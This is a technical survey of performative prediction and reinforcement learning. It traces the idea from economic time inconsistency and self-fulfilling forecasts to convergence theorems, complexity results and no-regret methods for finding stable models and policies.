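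Kydland and Prescott call the policy at which the process settles "consistent but suboptimal", which in performative terms means stable but not optimal. In their simplest example, the public forms an expectation of inflation, the government chooses the actual rate, and only inflation above the expected rate reduces unemployment.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Let the social loss be the unemployment rate plus one eighth of the square of inflation.

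| Government chooses | Loss if the public expects 0% | Loss if the public expects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% inflation | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2% inflation | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the public expects no inflation, the government does better by creating some. The public learns to expect this, and the economy ends up with 2% inflation, the same 5% unemployment and a loss of 5.5. That outcome is stable, since a return to zero inflation would raise the loss to 6.0 while the public still expected 2%. A government that could commit to zero inflation would have a loss of 5.0, which is the optimum.

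Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred simple rules that are hard to change. They suggested, for example, that new rules for taxes and money take effect only after two years. The problem can arise even when the government is neither foolish nor selfish. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

Kydland and Prescott's model closely parallels performative reinforcement learning, but the timing differs. People in their model respond to the policies they expect in the future, so the government needs to make a promise they believe. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it won't provide protection. People build there anyway because they know the government will pay for dams and levees once the houses exist. In the basic performative model, the environment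 responds to the current policy, so a music service can keep an optimal policy by not replacing it, whatever its listeners believe about next year.

### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists worried about reactions to forecasts long before they worried about reactions to policy rules. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. Some forecasters shared this worry. W. L. Crum of the Harvard Economic Service told students that in the summer of 1929 he had suppressed an assistant's finding that a sharp downturn was coming, partly because he feared that publishing it would harm the markets.

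A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. His classic example was a bank run, in which depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. The collapse appears to confirm their fears, even though the bank would have survived if they had not been afraid. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes the same mechanism in the stock market crash of October 1987. Banks feared that securities firms would go bankrupt and refused them credit, which threatened to force the firms to sell their shares and push prices down further.

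In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can in principle allow for such reactions. Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to her share. A pollster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because she will win 63%. In general, publishing a forecast $p$ produces the result

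$$R(p)=0.45+0.3\,p,$$

and the forecast comes true if $R(p)=p$, which happens at about 64.3%. If voters instead rally to the underdog, so that the 0.3 points count against her, the correct forecast is about 57.7%.

A forecast of this kind exists as long as $R$ is continuous and forecasts and results both lie between 0 and 1. The difference $R(p)-p$ is at least zero at $p=0$, because no result is below 0, and at most zero at $p=1$, because no result is above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. The 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities.

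This also proves that a stable point exists. If the pollster's loss is the squared error, the best forecast of the result that $p$ has produced is $R(p)$. Retraining replaces $p$ with $R(p)$, so the forecast stays the same only where $R(p) = p$. The stable forecast is also optimal here, because its error is zero. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when chance affects the outcome, as in the earlier coin example, or when the model is too simple to fit the data exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner emphasise this difference from the economic setting.

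Proving that a correct forecast exists does not show how to find it. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Social Predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. Experiments can supply some of this knowledge. In the survey experiment *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and the researchers found no sympathy effect for losing parties. But *On the Predictability of Economic Events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

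The result also depends on $R$ being continuous. In the previous section's traffic example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, so $R$ never equals the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can handle such jumps by randomising. If the traffic service announces 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half, the average outcome is 0.5 and the average forecast is almost the same. His method also finds suitable forecasts efficiently from data, a problem the 1954 proofs did not address.

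Like the stable models in the previous section, a forecast that comes true can still be a poor one. If an event's probability always equals the announced probability, every forecast is correct, but announcing 100% makes the event certain, while announcing 50% leaves it uncertain. Perdomo shows that a forecaster whose stated probabilities perfectly match the observed frequencies can still have the highest loss of any forecaster.

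Muth's theory of rational expectations (1961) extended self-consistency from a single forecaster to everyone in the market. Expectations are rational if they match, on average, what happens when everyone acts on them. A stable policy is self-consistent in a similar way, but the condition is that the learner's policy must be optimal in the environment it produces. The 2% outcome in the inflation example meets both conditions, since the public correctly expects 2% and the government can't do better with another rate given that expectation.

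### Theories that change markets

Sociologists took the argument beyond forecasts. Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie use "performativity" to describe how economic theories change the economies they describe. Their main case is the pricing of options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross described option pricing as the most successful theory in economics at explaining data (MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*).

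In *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that option pricing theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed. Traders used the theory to look for underpriced options to buy and overpriced ones to sell, which moves prices towards those given by the formula. After the 1987 crash, however, option prices departed from the simple formula and did not return to it. MacKenzie uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases in which using a theory makes the economy less like the theory describes.

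Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries that it may be too easy to call a theory performative. In a weak sense people "perform" the whole economy, because their actions produce it, but this is uninteresting. The opposite extreme, that any formula would have come true if enough authorities had endorsed it, is implausible because traders who lost money by following a bad formula would have a reason to abandon it.

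Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to using the word for economics. Saying "I apologise" is itself an apology, but publishing a pricing formula changes prices only if people learn the formula and trade on it, so the connection is causal. Performativity in machine learning is also causal, so by this standard the term is wrong there too, although the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

The investor George Soros described a similar loop, which he called reflexivity. Investors' opinions affect prices and the businesses behind them, and these changes then affect opinions. When banks lend more against property, for example, property prices rise, which makes the loans look safer and encourages more lending. Soros used the idea to argue against theories in which markets settle into equilibrium. The idea is hard to test because it does not specify when a loop will settle, grow or reverse.

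### What stays constant when policy changes

Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policies. In the Phillips curve example, the observed relation between inflation and output depends on policy, but he expected $b$ to be fairly stable. It reflects technology, such as how well goods keep in storage, and tastes, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later. An economist who knows these can work out how producers would behave under a rule that no government has tried, provided that producers understand the rule. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize calls building models that can predict this a daunting task.

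A music service could try the same approach by treating its listeners' tastes as fixed and predicting how they would use a different recommender. This may work if the recommender only changes which tracks listeners find. If months of recommendations also change what they enjoy, their tastes aren't fixed, and the service would need a theory of how tastes form. It would also have to assume that this process stays the same under a different recommender.

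When tastes change, economists also lose the fixed standard they used to compare policies. Kydland and Prescott could call the 2% outcome worse because they assumed an agreed, unchanging social objective. They mention Robert Pollak's earlier work on plans that pass through generations with different preferences. In his solution, each generation does what is best by its own preferences, given what later generations will do. This solution predicts how the plan will unfold but doesn't settle whose preferences should count, which is the question Carroll and colleagues raise about recommenders.

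Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, looks for something constant in retraining itself. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose actual watch time equals a video's quality plus twice its predicted watch time. Plain retraining would make the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes them settle at levels proportional to quality, so the platform ranks the videos correctly even though its watch-time predictions are wrong.

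The ranking is reliable only if promotion affects all videos equally. With a penalty weight of 4, Hardt's formula gives a video of quality 1 a final prediction of $1/(1+4-2)$, or one third, if promotion raises its watch time by twice the prediction. If promotion raises watch time by only the prediction itself, a video of the same quality ends up at one quarter, so the platform ranks it lower because promotion affects it less. Quality must also not depend on the recommender. If recommendations change what viewers regard as a good video, there is no fixed ranking for retraining to recover.

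## When does repeated retraining settle on a stable policy?

Repeated retraining settles if each round removes enough of the remaining error. In the earlier coin example, retraining moves the forecast from 0.2 to 0.24 and then 0.248. The distance to the stable point at 0.25 falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and then 0.002, so each round leaves a fifth of the previous error. If the coins move against the forecast instead, the forecast overshoots the stable point each time (0.2, 0.16, 0.168), but the error shrinks just as fast.

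An update rule like this is a contraction, which means it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction leads from every starting point to the same fixed point, a point the rule leaves unchanged. There can be only one, because the rule would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both in place.

### The condition for prediction

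Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining a predictive model is a contraction if the data react mildly enough. They measure the reaction by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits this distance per unit of change in the model. As before, $\kappa$ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards. The theorem also needs a smoothness constant $\beta$, which limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or a data point changes. If $G(\theta)$ is the model that retraining produces after $\theta$, then

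$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\kappa}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point whenever $\varepsilon<\kappa/\beta$.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. On the data from $\theta'$, the average loss has zero slope at its minimum, $G(\theta')$. On the data from $\theta$, the slope at that point is at most $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$ in size, because the two data sets are at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\kappa$, the point must lie within $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|/\kappa$ of the new minimum, $G(\theta)$. (The full proof also covers minima at the edge of the allowed range.) In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ both equal 2, so the theorem guarantees that each round keeps at most a fifth of the error, and each round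 in fact keeps exactly a fifth.

Convergence can still be slow. If each round of retraining leaves a fifth of the previous round's error, reducing an error of 0.25 to 0.001 takes four rounds. If each round leaves 99%, it takes about 550 rounds, or 46 years of monthly retraining.

### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. In the first, the loss is $\beta y\theta$, which has no curvature in $\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome is $y=\varepsilon\theta$. Deploying any positive $\theta$ makes the outcome positive, so retraining picks −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so retraining picks 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, and never reaches the stable point at 0.

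The second loss has enough curvature but isn't smooth, because its slope jumps at one point. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, retraining goes from 2 to −5 and back.

In the third, the loss is the squared error, for which $\kappa=\beta$, and the outcome is $1+\varepsilon\theta$. If $\varepsilon=1$, each round adds 1 to $\theta$, so there is no stable point. If $\varepsilon=1.5$, there is a stable point at −2, but a learner that starts at 0 moves to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, getting further from the stable point each time.

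So a general theorem cannot drop any of the conditions, but retraining may still converge in a particular problem that violates them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people, with applicants who adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Full retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivities, even though only the lowest value they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. It diverged at high sensitivities. The simulated applicants followed a formula, so the results don't show whether real people would react mildly enough for retraining to converge.

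A learner can also take a single gradient step between deployments instead of fully retraining the model. For very small steps, Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence only for $\varepsilon<\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)$, which is stricter than the condition for full retraining, and they left open whether the stricter condition is necessary. It is unnecessary because curvature pulls two models together at a rate of at least $\kappa$, while the reaction of the data pushes them apart at a rate of at most $\varepsilon\beta$, so small enough steps converge whenever $\varepsilon<\kappa/\beta$.

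### From models to policies

For policies, Mandal and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove the earlier result that a stable solution exists if the sensitivities are finite. Each occupancy measure $d$ produces an environment, and the occupancy measures that are best in that environment are the best replies to $d$. There may be several, because actions can tie. By Kakutani's theorem, some $d$ is a best reply to itself, provided that the set of best replies does not change abruptly as $d$ changes and that a blend of two best replies to the same $d$ is also a best reply to it. The blending condition holds because the total reward in a given environment is linear in the occupancy measure, so a blend of two equally good occupancy measures is as good as either.

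But retraining may not find the stable solution. Suppose listeners tire of whatever they hear, so jazz gives a reward equal to the share of pop in the playlist, and pop gives a reward equal to the share of jazz. Playing each genre half the time is stable and also optimal, with an average reward of one half per track. A service that starts with only jazz will see that pop has the higher reward and switch to only pop, then switch back for the same reason. Its reward is always zero because listeners are tired of the genre it is playing.

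The total reward is linear, like the loss in the first counterexample, so it has no curvature. Mandal and colleagues add curvature with the penalty introduced earlier, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the service has 10 units of time to divide, and each round of retraining now multiplies its distance from an even split by $-1/(10\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the time for jazz goes from 10 to 2.5, 6.25 and 4.375, approaching 5. In this example, retraining converges for any $\lambda$ above 0.1.

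If deployment changes only the rewards, repeated retraining converges whenever $\lambda>\epsilon_r$, where $\epsilon_r$ is the sensitivity of the rewards, regardless of the number of states or the length of the horizon. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as projecting $r/\lambda$ onto the set of feasible occupancy measures. This set is convex and does not change, so projecting onto it never increases the distance between two points. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies distances by at most $\epsilon_r/\lambda$, which is less than 1 when $\lambda>\epsilon_r$.

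The penalty can also remove good stable policies. In the earlier example of listeners who come to like whatever they hear most, two policies were stable: playing only jazz, which earned 1 per step, and playing only pop, which earned 0.5. A penalty large enough to guarantee convergence by making retraining a contraction leaves only one stable policy, because a contraction has only one fixed point. With $\lambda=0.15$, retraining ends up playing jazz two thirds of the time wherever it starts, and earns 0.5 per step, the same as playing only pop.

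### When the transitions change too

The simple rule fails when deployment changes the transitions, because the set of feasible occupancy measures then changes too. The proof for prediction evaluates the old best model on the new data, but in reinforcement learning the old occupancy measure may not be feasible in the new environment.

Mandal and colleagues avoid this by working with the dual problem. Instead of requiring the time entering and leaving each state to balance, they attach a price $h(s)$ to each state and charge for any imbalance. Given the prices, the best amount of time for each pair, wherever it is positive, is

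$$d(s,a)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[r(s,a)-h(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

The policy spends more time on a state-action pair if its reward is high or if it leads to states with high Lagrange multipliers. These multipliers can be any real numbers, and the remaining task is to find the values that minimise a function. The transitions affect this function but not the set of values to choose from, much as the data do in prediction.

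The contraction argument then works for the prices, and the formula above carries the result back to the occupancy measure. No single smoothness constant covers all prices, because changes in the transitions matter more when prices are large, but the best prices have a combined size of at most $3S/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. Their theorem states that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

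$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the sensitivity of the transitions.

The published proof has a gap. It treats the transition matrices as symmetric, as if moving from one state to another were always as likely as moving back, to show that the dual problem has enough curvature. Without symmetry, the curvature can be smaller by a factor of up to $S$, and the same argument would require an even larger penalty.

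### How large the penalty must be

Even the condition as stated is very demanding. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.001, $\lambda$ must exceed about 197,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, but the penalty is at least about 247,000. The penalty is smallest when the policy spends equal time on all 40 state-action pairs.

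The policy that the theorem guarantees therefore barely depends on the reward. With the transitions held fixed, replacing all 40 rewards with any others between 0 and 1 would move the occupancy measure, whose entries add up to 10, by a distance of at most 0.00003. Retraining converges because the learner barely reacts to its data. Both sensitivities would have to be below about five in a billion for the required $\lambda$ to fall to 1.

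Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best reply once the penalty is removed. The bound is a constant times $S^{3/2}(\epsilon_r+S\epsilon_p)/(1-\gamma)^6$. If the constant is 1, the bound is about 350,000 in the example, where the shortfall cannot exceed 10.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The example of listeners who tire of what they hear has one state, $\epsilon_r = 0.1$ and transitions that don't change. The theorem requires a $\lambda$ above 24,000 here, but retraining settles on a stable policy for any $\lambda$ above 0.1.

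### Retraining in a grid world

In Mandal and colleagues' own experiments, retraining converges with much smaller penalties. A learner guides an actor across a grid to a goal with a reward of 1. Each step subtracts 0.01 or 0.02 from the reward, and some cells subtract 0.5. Other agents, the followers, can overrule the learner's moves, and each override subtracts 0.05. Each follower's map is faulty because every ordinary or hazardous cell had a 30% chance of being redrawn at random, so the follower may intervene when it shouldn't. After every deployment, the followers adapt to the learner's new policy, and this changes where the learner's moves lead.

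A sharpness parameter controls how strongly the followers favour the choice that looks best to them. If one option is worth 0.05 more than another, they choose it about 1.6 times as often at a sharpness of 10 and about 22,000 times as often at 200. At 200, a slight change in the learner's policy can therefore reverse what they do. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly but did not converge at a sharpness of 200. With the sharpness fixed at 10, it converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ increased.

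This matches the theory's prediction, though the penalty used was far from the theoretical one. The reported results cover how much the policy changed between rounds and how close it was to the best penalised solution, but not how well the final policy reached the goal. A penalty with $\lambda=1$ is also not obviously small when most steps reduce the reward by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Mandal and colleagues also tried gradient steps. After each step the learner has to move to the nearest occupancy measure that is feasible under the new transitions:

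$$d_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{C}_t}\big((1-\eta\lambda)\,d_t+\eta\, r_t\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the current feasible set and $\mathrm{Proj}$ finds its closest point. In the grid world, small steps converged, steps near $1/\lambda$ converged fastest and large steps diverged.

The theorem for this method sets $\eta=1/\lambda$. At that step size, $d_t$ drops out of the formula, and the step lands on the feasible point closest to $r_t/\lambda$, which is the full solution of the penalised problem. The theorem therefore gives a second condition for full retraining. In the ten-state example, this condition would need a $\lambda$ of only about 102, but it also requires $\epsilon_p$ to be below about 0.00000014, whatever the penalty. The two conditions for the same procedure differ so much that both seem to reflect the methods of proof more than the behaviour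 of retraining.

### Learning from a limited log

The results so far assume that the learner observes each new environment completely. With finite data, retraining can only reach a neighbourhood of the stable point, because each round adds sampling error. For prediction, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee holds for only half the sensitivity allowed under complete observation, and the number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. In their lending simulation, where each record has ten features and an outcome, halving the size of the neighbourhood would require 2,048 times as many samples.

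For policies, Mandal and colleagues also need the coverage condition mentioned earlier, because a log contains only what the deployed policy did. The condition requires a number $B$ such that the best solution for the new environment spends at most $B$ times as long on any state-action pair as the deployed policy did. If the deployed policy spends 0.1 units of time on new tracks and the best solution would spend 5, $B$ must be at least 50. If the deployed policy never plays new tracks and the best solution would, no $B$ is large enough and the guarantee does not apply. The required sample size grows with $B^2$, and halving the permitted error multiplies the sample size by 16.

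The learner can use such a log to estimate the rewards and transitions and then solve the penalised problem, or it can estimate the combined problem of times and prices directly by reweighting each logged step. In the grid world, both methods settled closer to the stable solution with more recorded journeys. The direct method was more accurate with 500 or 1,000 journeys per round.

### Problems with very many states

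A music service cannot treat every possible listening history as a separate state. A linear Markov decision process instead describes each state-action pair with $D$ numbers, called features. The reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, and deploying a policy changes the weights. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* proves that retraining can converge here too, under conditions that depend on $D$ rather than on the number of states.

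The penalty now applies to each feature's total, weighted by the time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Two occupancy measures with the same totals incur the same penalty, so the curvature the earlier proof relied on can disappear. Mandal and Radanovic assume that different feasible occupancy measures have noticeably different totals. They then bound each round's error by a multiple of the errors in the two rounds before it, and show that a large enough $\lambda$ makes the errors shrink to zero.

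The result also improves the guarantee for small problems, where each state-action pair can have its own feature. But it adds a cap on the sensitivity of the transitions, and no choice of penalty can remove this cap. In the example with ten states and four actions, the cap is about 0.00009 with the constants that Mandal and Radanovic choose for this case.

| Sensitivity of rewards | Sensitivity of transitions | Required $\lambda$, original theorem | Required $\lambda$, linear theorem |
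|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 197,000 | no guarantee |
| 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 15,800 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 7,590 | 0.003 |

With $\lambda=0.045$, the penalty is at most about 2.3, so the reward still matters. For environments that react this weakly, the newer theorem guarantees a policy that a designer might want to use.

The number of samples required grows as $D^5/((1-\gamma)^2\delta^4)$, where $D$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is the permitted error. This does not depend on the number of states, but for 40 features, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, it is about $10^{14}$, ignoring constant factors. The coverage condition is easier to meet, because the log only needs to vary in the features of the tracks that the best policy would play, even if the deployed policy has not played all of those tracks.

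Mandal and Radanovic report no experiments, but they calculate an upper limit on the sensitivity for followers like those in the grid world. The limit is proportional to the followers' sharpness. With two actions for each side, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a sharpness of 10, it allows rewards to change by 16,000 per unit of change in the policy, although no reward can change by more than 1. With several followers, the limit grows exponentially in their number. They also warn that a stable policy may not exist for neural networks, which are not linear in this sense.

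### Learners that update as they go

Many reinforcement learning systems update continually instead of retraining in separate rounds. A value-based learner, for example, keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studied such learners when rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. Its model predates performative reinforcement learning but maps policies to environments in essentially the same way.

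One example is self-driving cars. If each car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers would treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the data might favour careful driving. Once drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which would reduce the advantage of careful driving.

Bell and colleagues show that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable, a term from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value, given that the agent follows that policy. If the environment is held fixed, a policy with this property in every state is optimal, so it is stable in the sense used here. The result assumes that the learner explores every action indefinitely, increasingly favours the action that looks best, and has value estimates that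 become accurate if its policy settles. Standard methods such as Q-learning can meet these conditions when the environment changes continuously with the policy.

The learner may therefore be unable to settle on the optimal policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box or take both that box and an open one, and a predictor who knows the agent's policy has filled the closed box accordingly. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent takes only the closed box with probability $p$, that choice pays $10p$ on average, while taking both pays $10p+5$. Under any fixed policy, taking both pays 5 more, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5. Always taking only the closed box would earn 10. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking only the closed box, but only because it never finds out that taking both pays more.

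Some learners cannot converge. Bell and colleagues' version of the Death in Damascus problem has the same structure as the example of listeners who tire of what they hear, with two cities in place of the two genres. Death tends to go to the city that the traveller's policy is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy chooses each city with probability one half. A learner that picks the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional random exploration, never gives the two cities equal probability, so its policy cannot settle.

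A softmax learner does better because it chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated values. A temperature controls how evenly it spreads its choices, much as $\lambda$ does in retraining. Unlike $\lambda$, the temperature is lowered towards zero during learning in Bell and colleagues' method. In thousands of simulated runs of a lopsided version of the problem, where the ratifiable policy chooses one city two thirds of the time, the learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

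Slow cooling does not always lead to a stable policy. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that every continuous environment has a ratifiable policy. But they also construct a continuous problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the three, and small departures from it tend to grow. They prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges to that mix. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Learners cycled between the three moves, and the cycles kept getting longer when learners occasionally explored at random. If the environment responds discontinuously, there may be no ratifiable policy, which is why Mandal looks for stable mixtures of policies instead.

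## Can stability be reached when the response is strong or abrupt?

For prediction, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if $\rho=\varepsilon\beta/\kappa$ is below 1. Each round leaves at most a fraction $\rho$ of the previous error. If $\rho$ is above 1, a stable model still exists as long as the data change continuously with the model and the parameters lie in a bounded convex set. Retraining may not find that model, though another method might.

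### The difficulty of finding a single stable model

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when $\rho$ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but finding it may take extremely long. Its defining problem is like finding a dead end in a huge network of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street in and one street out. A traveller who starts at a junction with no street in must eventually reach a dead end, because the network is finite and the traveller can never return to a junction already visited. But if each junction's label has 100 binary digits, there can be $2^{100}$ junctions on the way.

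A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is one of those problems, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

The proof disguises a hard problem as a prediction problem. Let $T$ be a continuous rule whose fixed point is hard to find. Suppose that deploying parameters $x$ produces the outcome

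$$g(x)=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,T(x),$$

and that the loss is half the squared distance between parameters and outcome. Retraining from $x$ then returns $g(x)$, which moves a share $\lambda$ of the way towards $T(x)$. It stays put only where $T(x)=x$, so a stable model is a fixed point of $T$. A small $\lambda$ brings $\rho$ close to 1, at the price of a stricter tolerance, because a model that barely moves under $g$ may still be far from a fixed point of $T$. With a tolerance of 0.001, problems with $\rho$ no higher than about 1.07 are already hard.

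The problem remains hard even when the outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, if each parameter must stay between 0 and 1. Without these bounds, finding a stable model would only require solving a set of linear equations.

PPAD-completeness is strong evidence of difficulty but doesn't prove that no fast method exists. Anagnostides and colleagues also have a result that doesn't assume PPAD-complete problems are hard. If a method learns about the environment only by submitting a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed tolerance.

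These are worst-case results, and a particular platform's problem may be much easier. With a single parameter and a continuous response, for example, a learner can find a stable point by repeatedly halving an interval. A learner could also add a penalty large enough to bring $\rho$ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the earlier example of listeners who like whatever they hear most, the penalty eliminated the equilibrium of playing only jazz.

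### Choosing among models at random

The difficulty disappears for many prediction problems if the learner may use a mixture, drawing one model at random for each deployment. Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\theta')$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that $\theta'$ produces. A mixture $\mu$ is stable, up to a tolerance $\tau$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta',\theta)+\tau.$$

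The left side is the models' average loss when each is evaluated on the data it produced. The right side is the loss of a single alternative model $\theta'$ on the same pooled data. If the mixture contains only one model, the condition is the ordinary definition of stability.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show how to find such a mixture without any assumption about how people respond. They use online learning, in which a learner chooses $\theta_t$ in each round and then sees a loss function $\ell_t$. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight:

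$$\text{Regret}_T=\max_{\theta}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta)\big).$$

An algorithm has no regret if $\text{Regret}_T/T$ goes to zero for any sequence of loss functions, even if an opponent picks each one after seeing $\theta_t$. Online gradient descent has no regret if the losses are convex, meaning they never curve downwards, and both their slopes and the range of parameters are bounded.

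The argument from regret to stability has four steps:

1. In each round, the learner deploys $\theta_t$, observes a data point $z_t$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, and uses $\ell(z_t;\theta)$ as that round's loss function. The population's response depends on $\theta_t$, but the algorithm can already cope with an opponent who sees $\theta_t$.
2. By the definition of regret, the learner's average loss on the observed data exceeds that of any fixed rival by at most $\text{Regret}_T/T$.
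3. Given everything that happened before, $z_t$ is a fair draw from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. Replacing the observed losses with expected losses therefore makes no difference on average.
4. Averaging over the rounds is the same as drawing one of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ with equal probability. The uniform mixture over these models is therefore stable up to $\text{Regret}_T/T$, on average over the data.

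The environment's response can be arbitrarily strong or abrupt, because the proof compares models only on data that the learner's own deployments produced. The rival model therefore does not affect the data.

In the earlier traffic example, plain retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. Mixing these two forecasts equally doesn't help, because each has the maximum loss of 1. A constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes.

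The learner has to fit the whole history instead of only the latest round. For squared error, this means forecasting the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts are

$$0,\;1,\;\tfrac12,\;\tfrac13,\;\tfrac12,\;\tfrac25,\;\tfrac12,\;\tfrac37,\;\dots$$

and they close in on one half. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is exactly one half and 1 when it is slightly lower, so both outcomes keep occurring. After 100 rounds, the average loss is about 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast. The gap of 0.025 keeps shrinking as the rounds go on.

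It never reaches zero, because no mixture is exactly stable in this example. Every forecast has a loss of at least 0.25, and only a forecast of one half has a loss that low. But a forecaster who always announced one half would always see the outcome 0, so a rival forecast of 0 would be perfect. In general, mixtures can come as close to stability as the learner likes but may never reach it.

That fact comes from a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), which also shows that the loss must be convex. Its counterexample uses the loss $1-(z-\theta)^2$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $z$ that always equals the deployed $\theta$. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data, the highest possible. For any mixture, however, either $\theta'=0$ or $\theta'=1$ has an average loss of at most three quarters on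 the same data, so every mixture has a gap of at least one quarter.

The second paper mainly aims to reduce the number of deployments. A platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For general convex losses, gradient descent needs about $1/\tau^2$ deployments to reach tolerance $\tau$. The newer method needs about $d\log(1/\tau)$ for $d$ parameters. It uses the slope of the loss after each deployment to cut away part of the remaining range of parameters, and later computes the mixture's weights without further deployments. With 10 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the newer method needs about 46 deployments and gradient descent about 10,000, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

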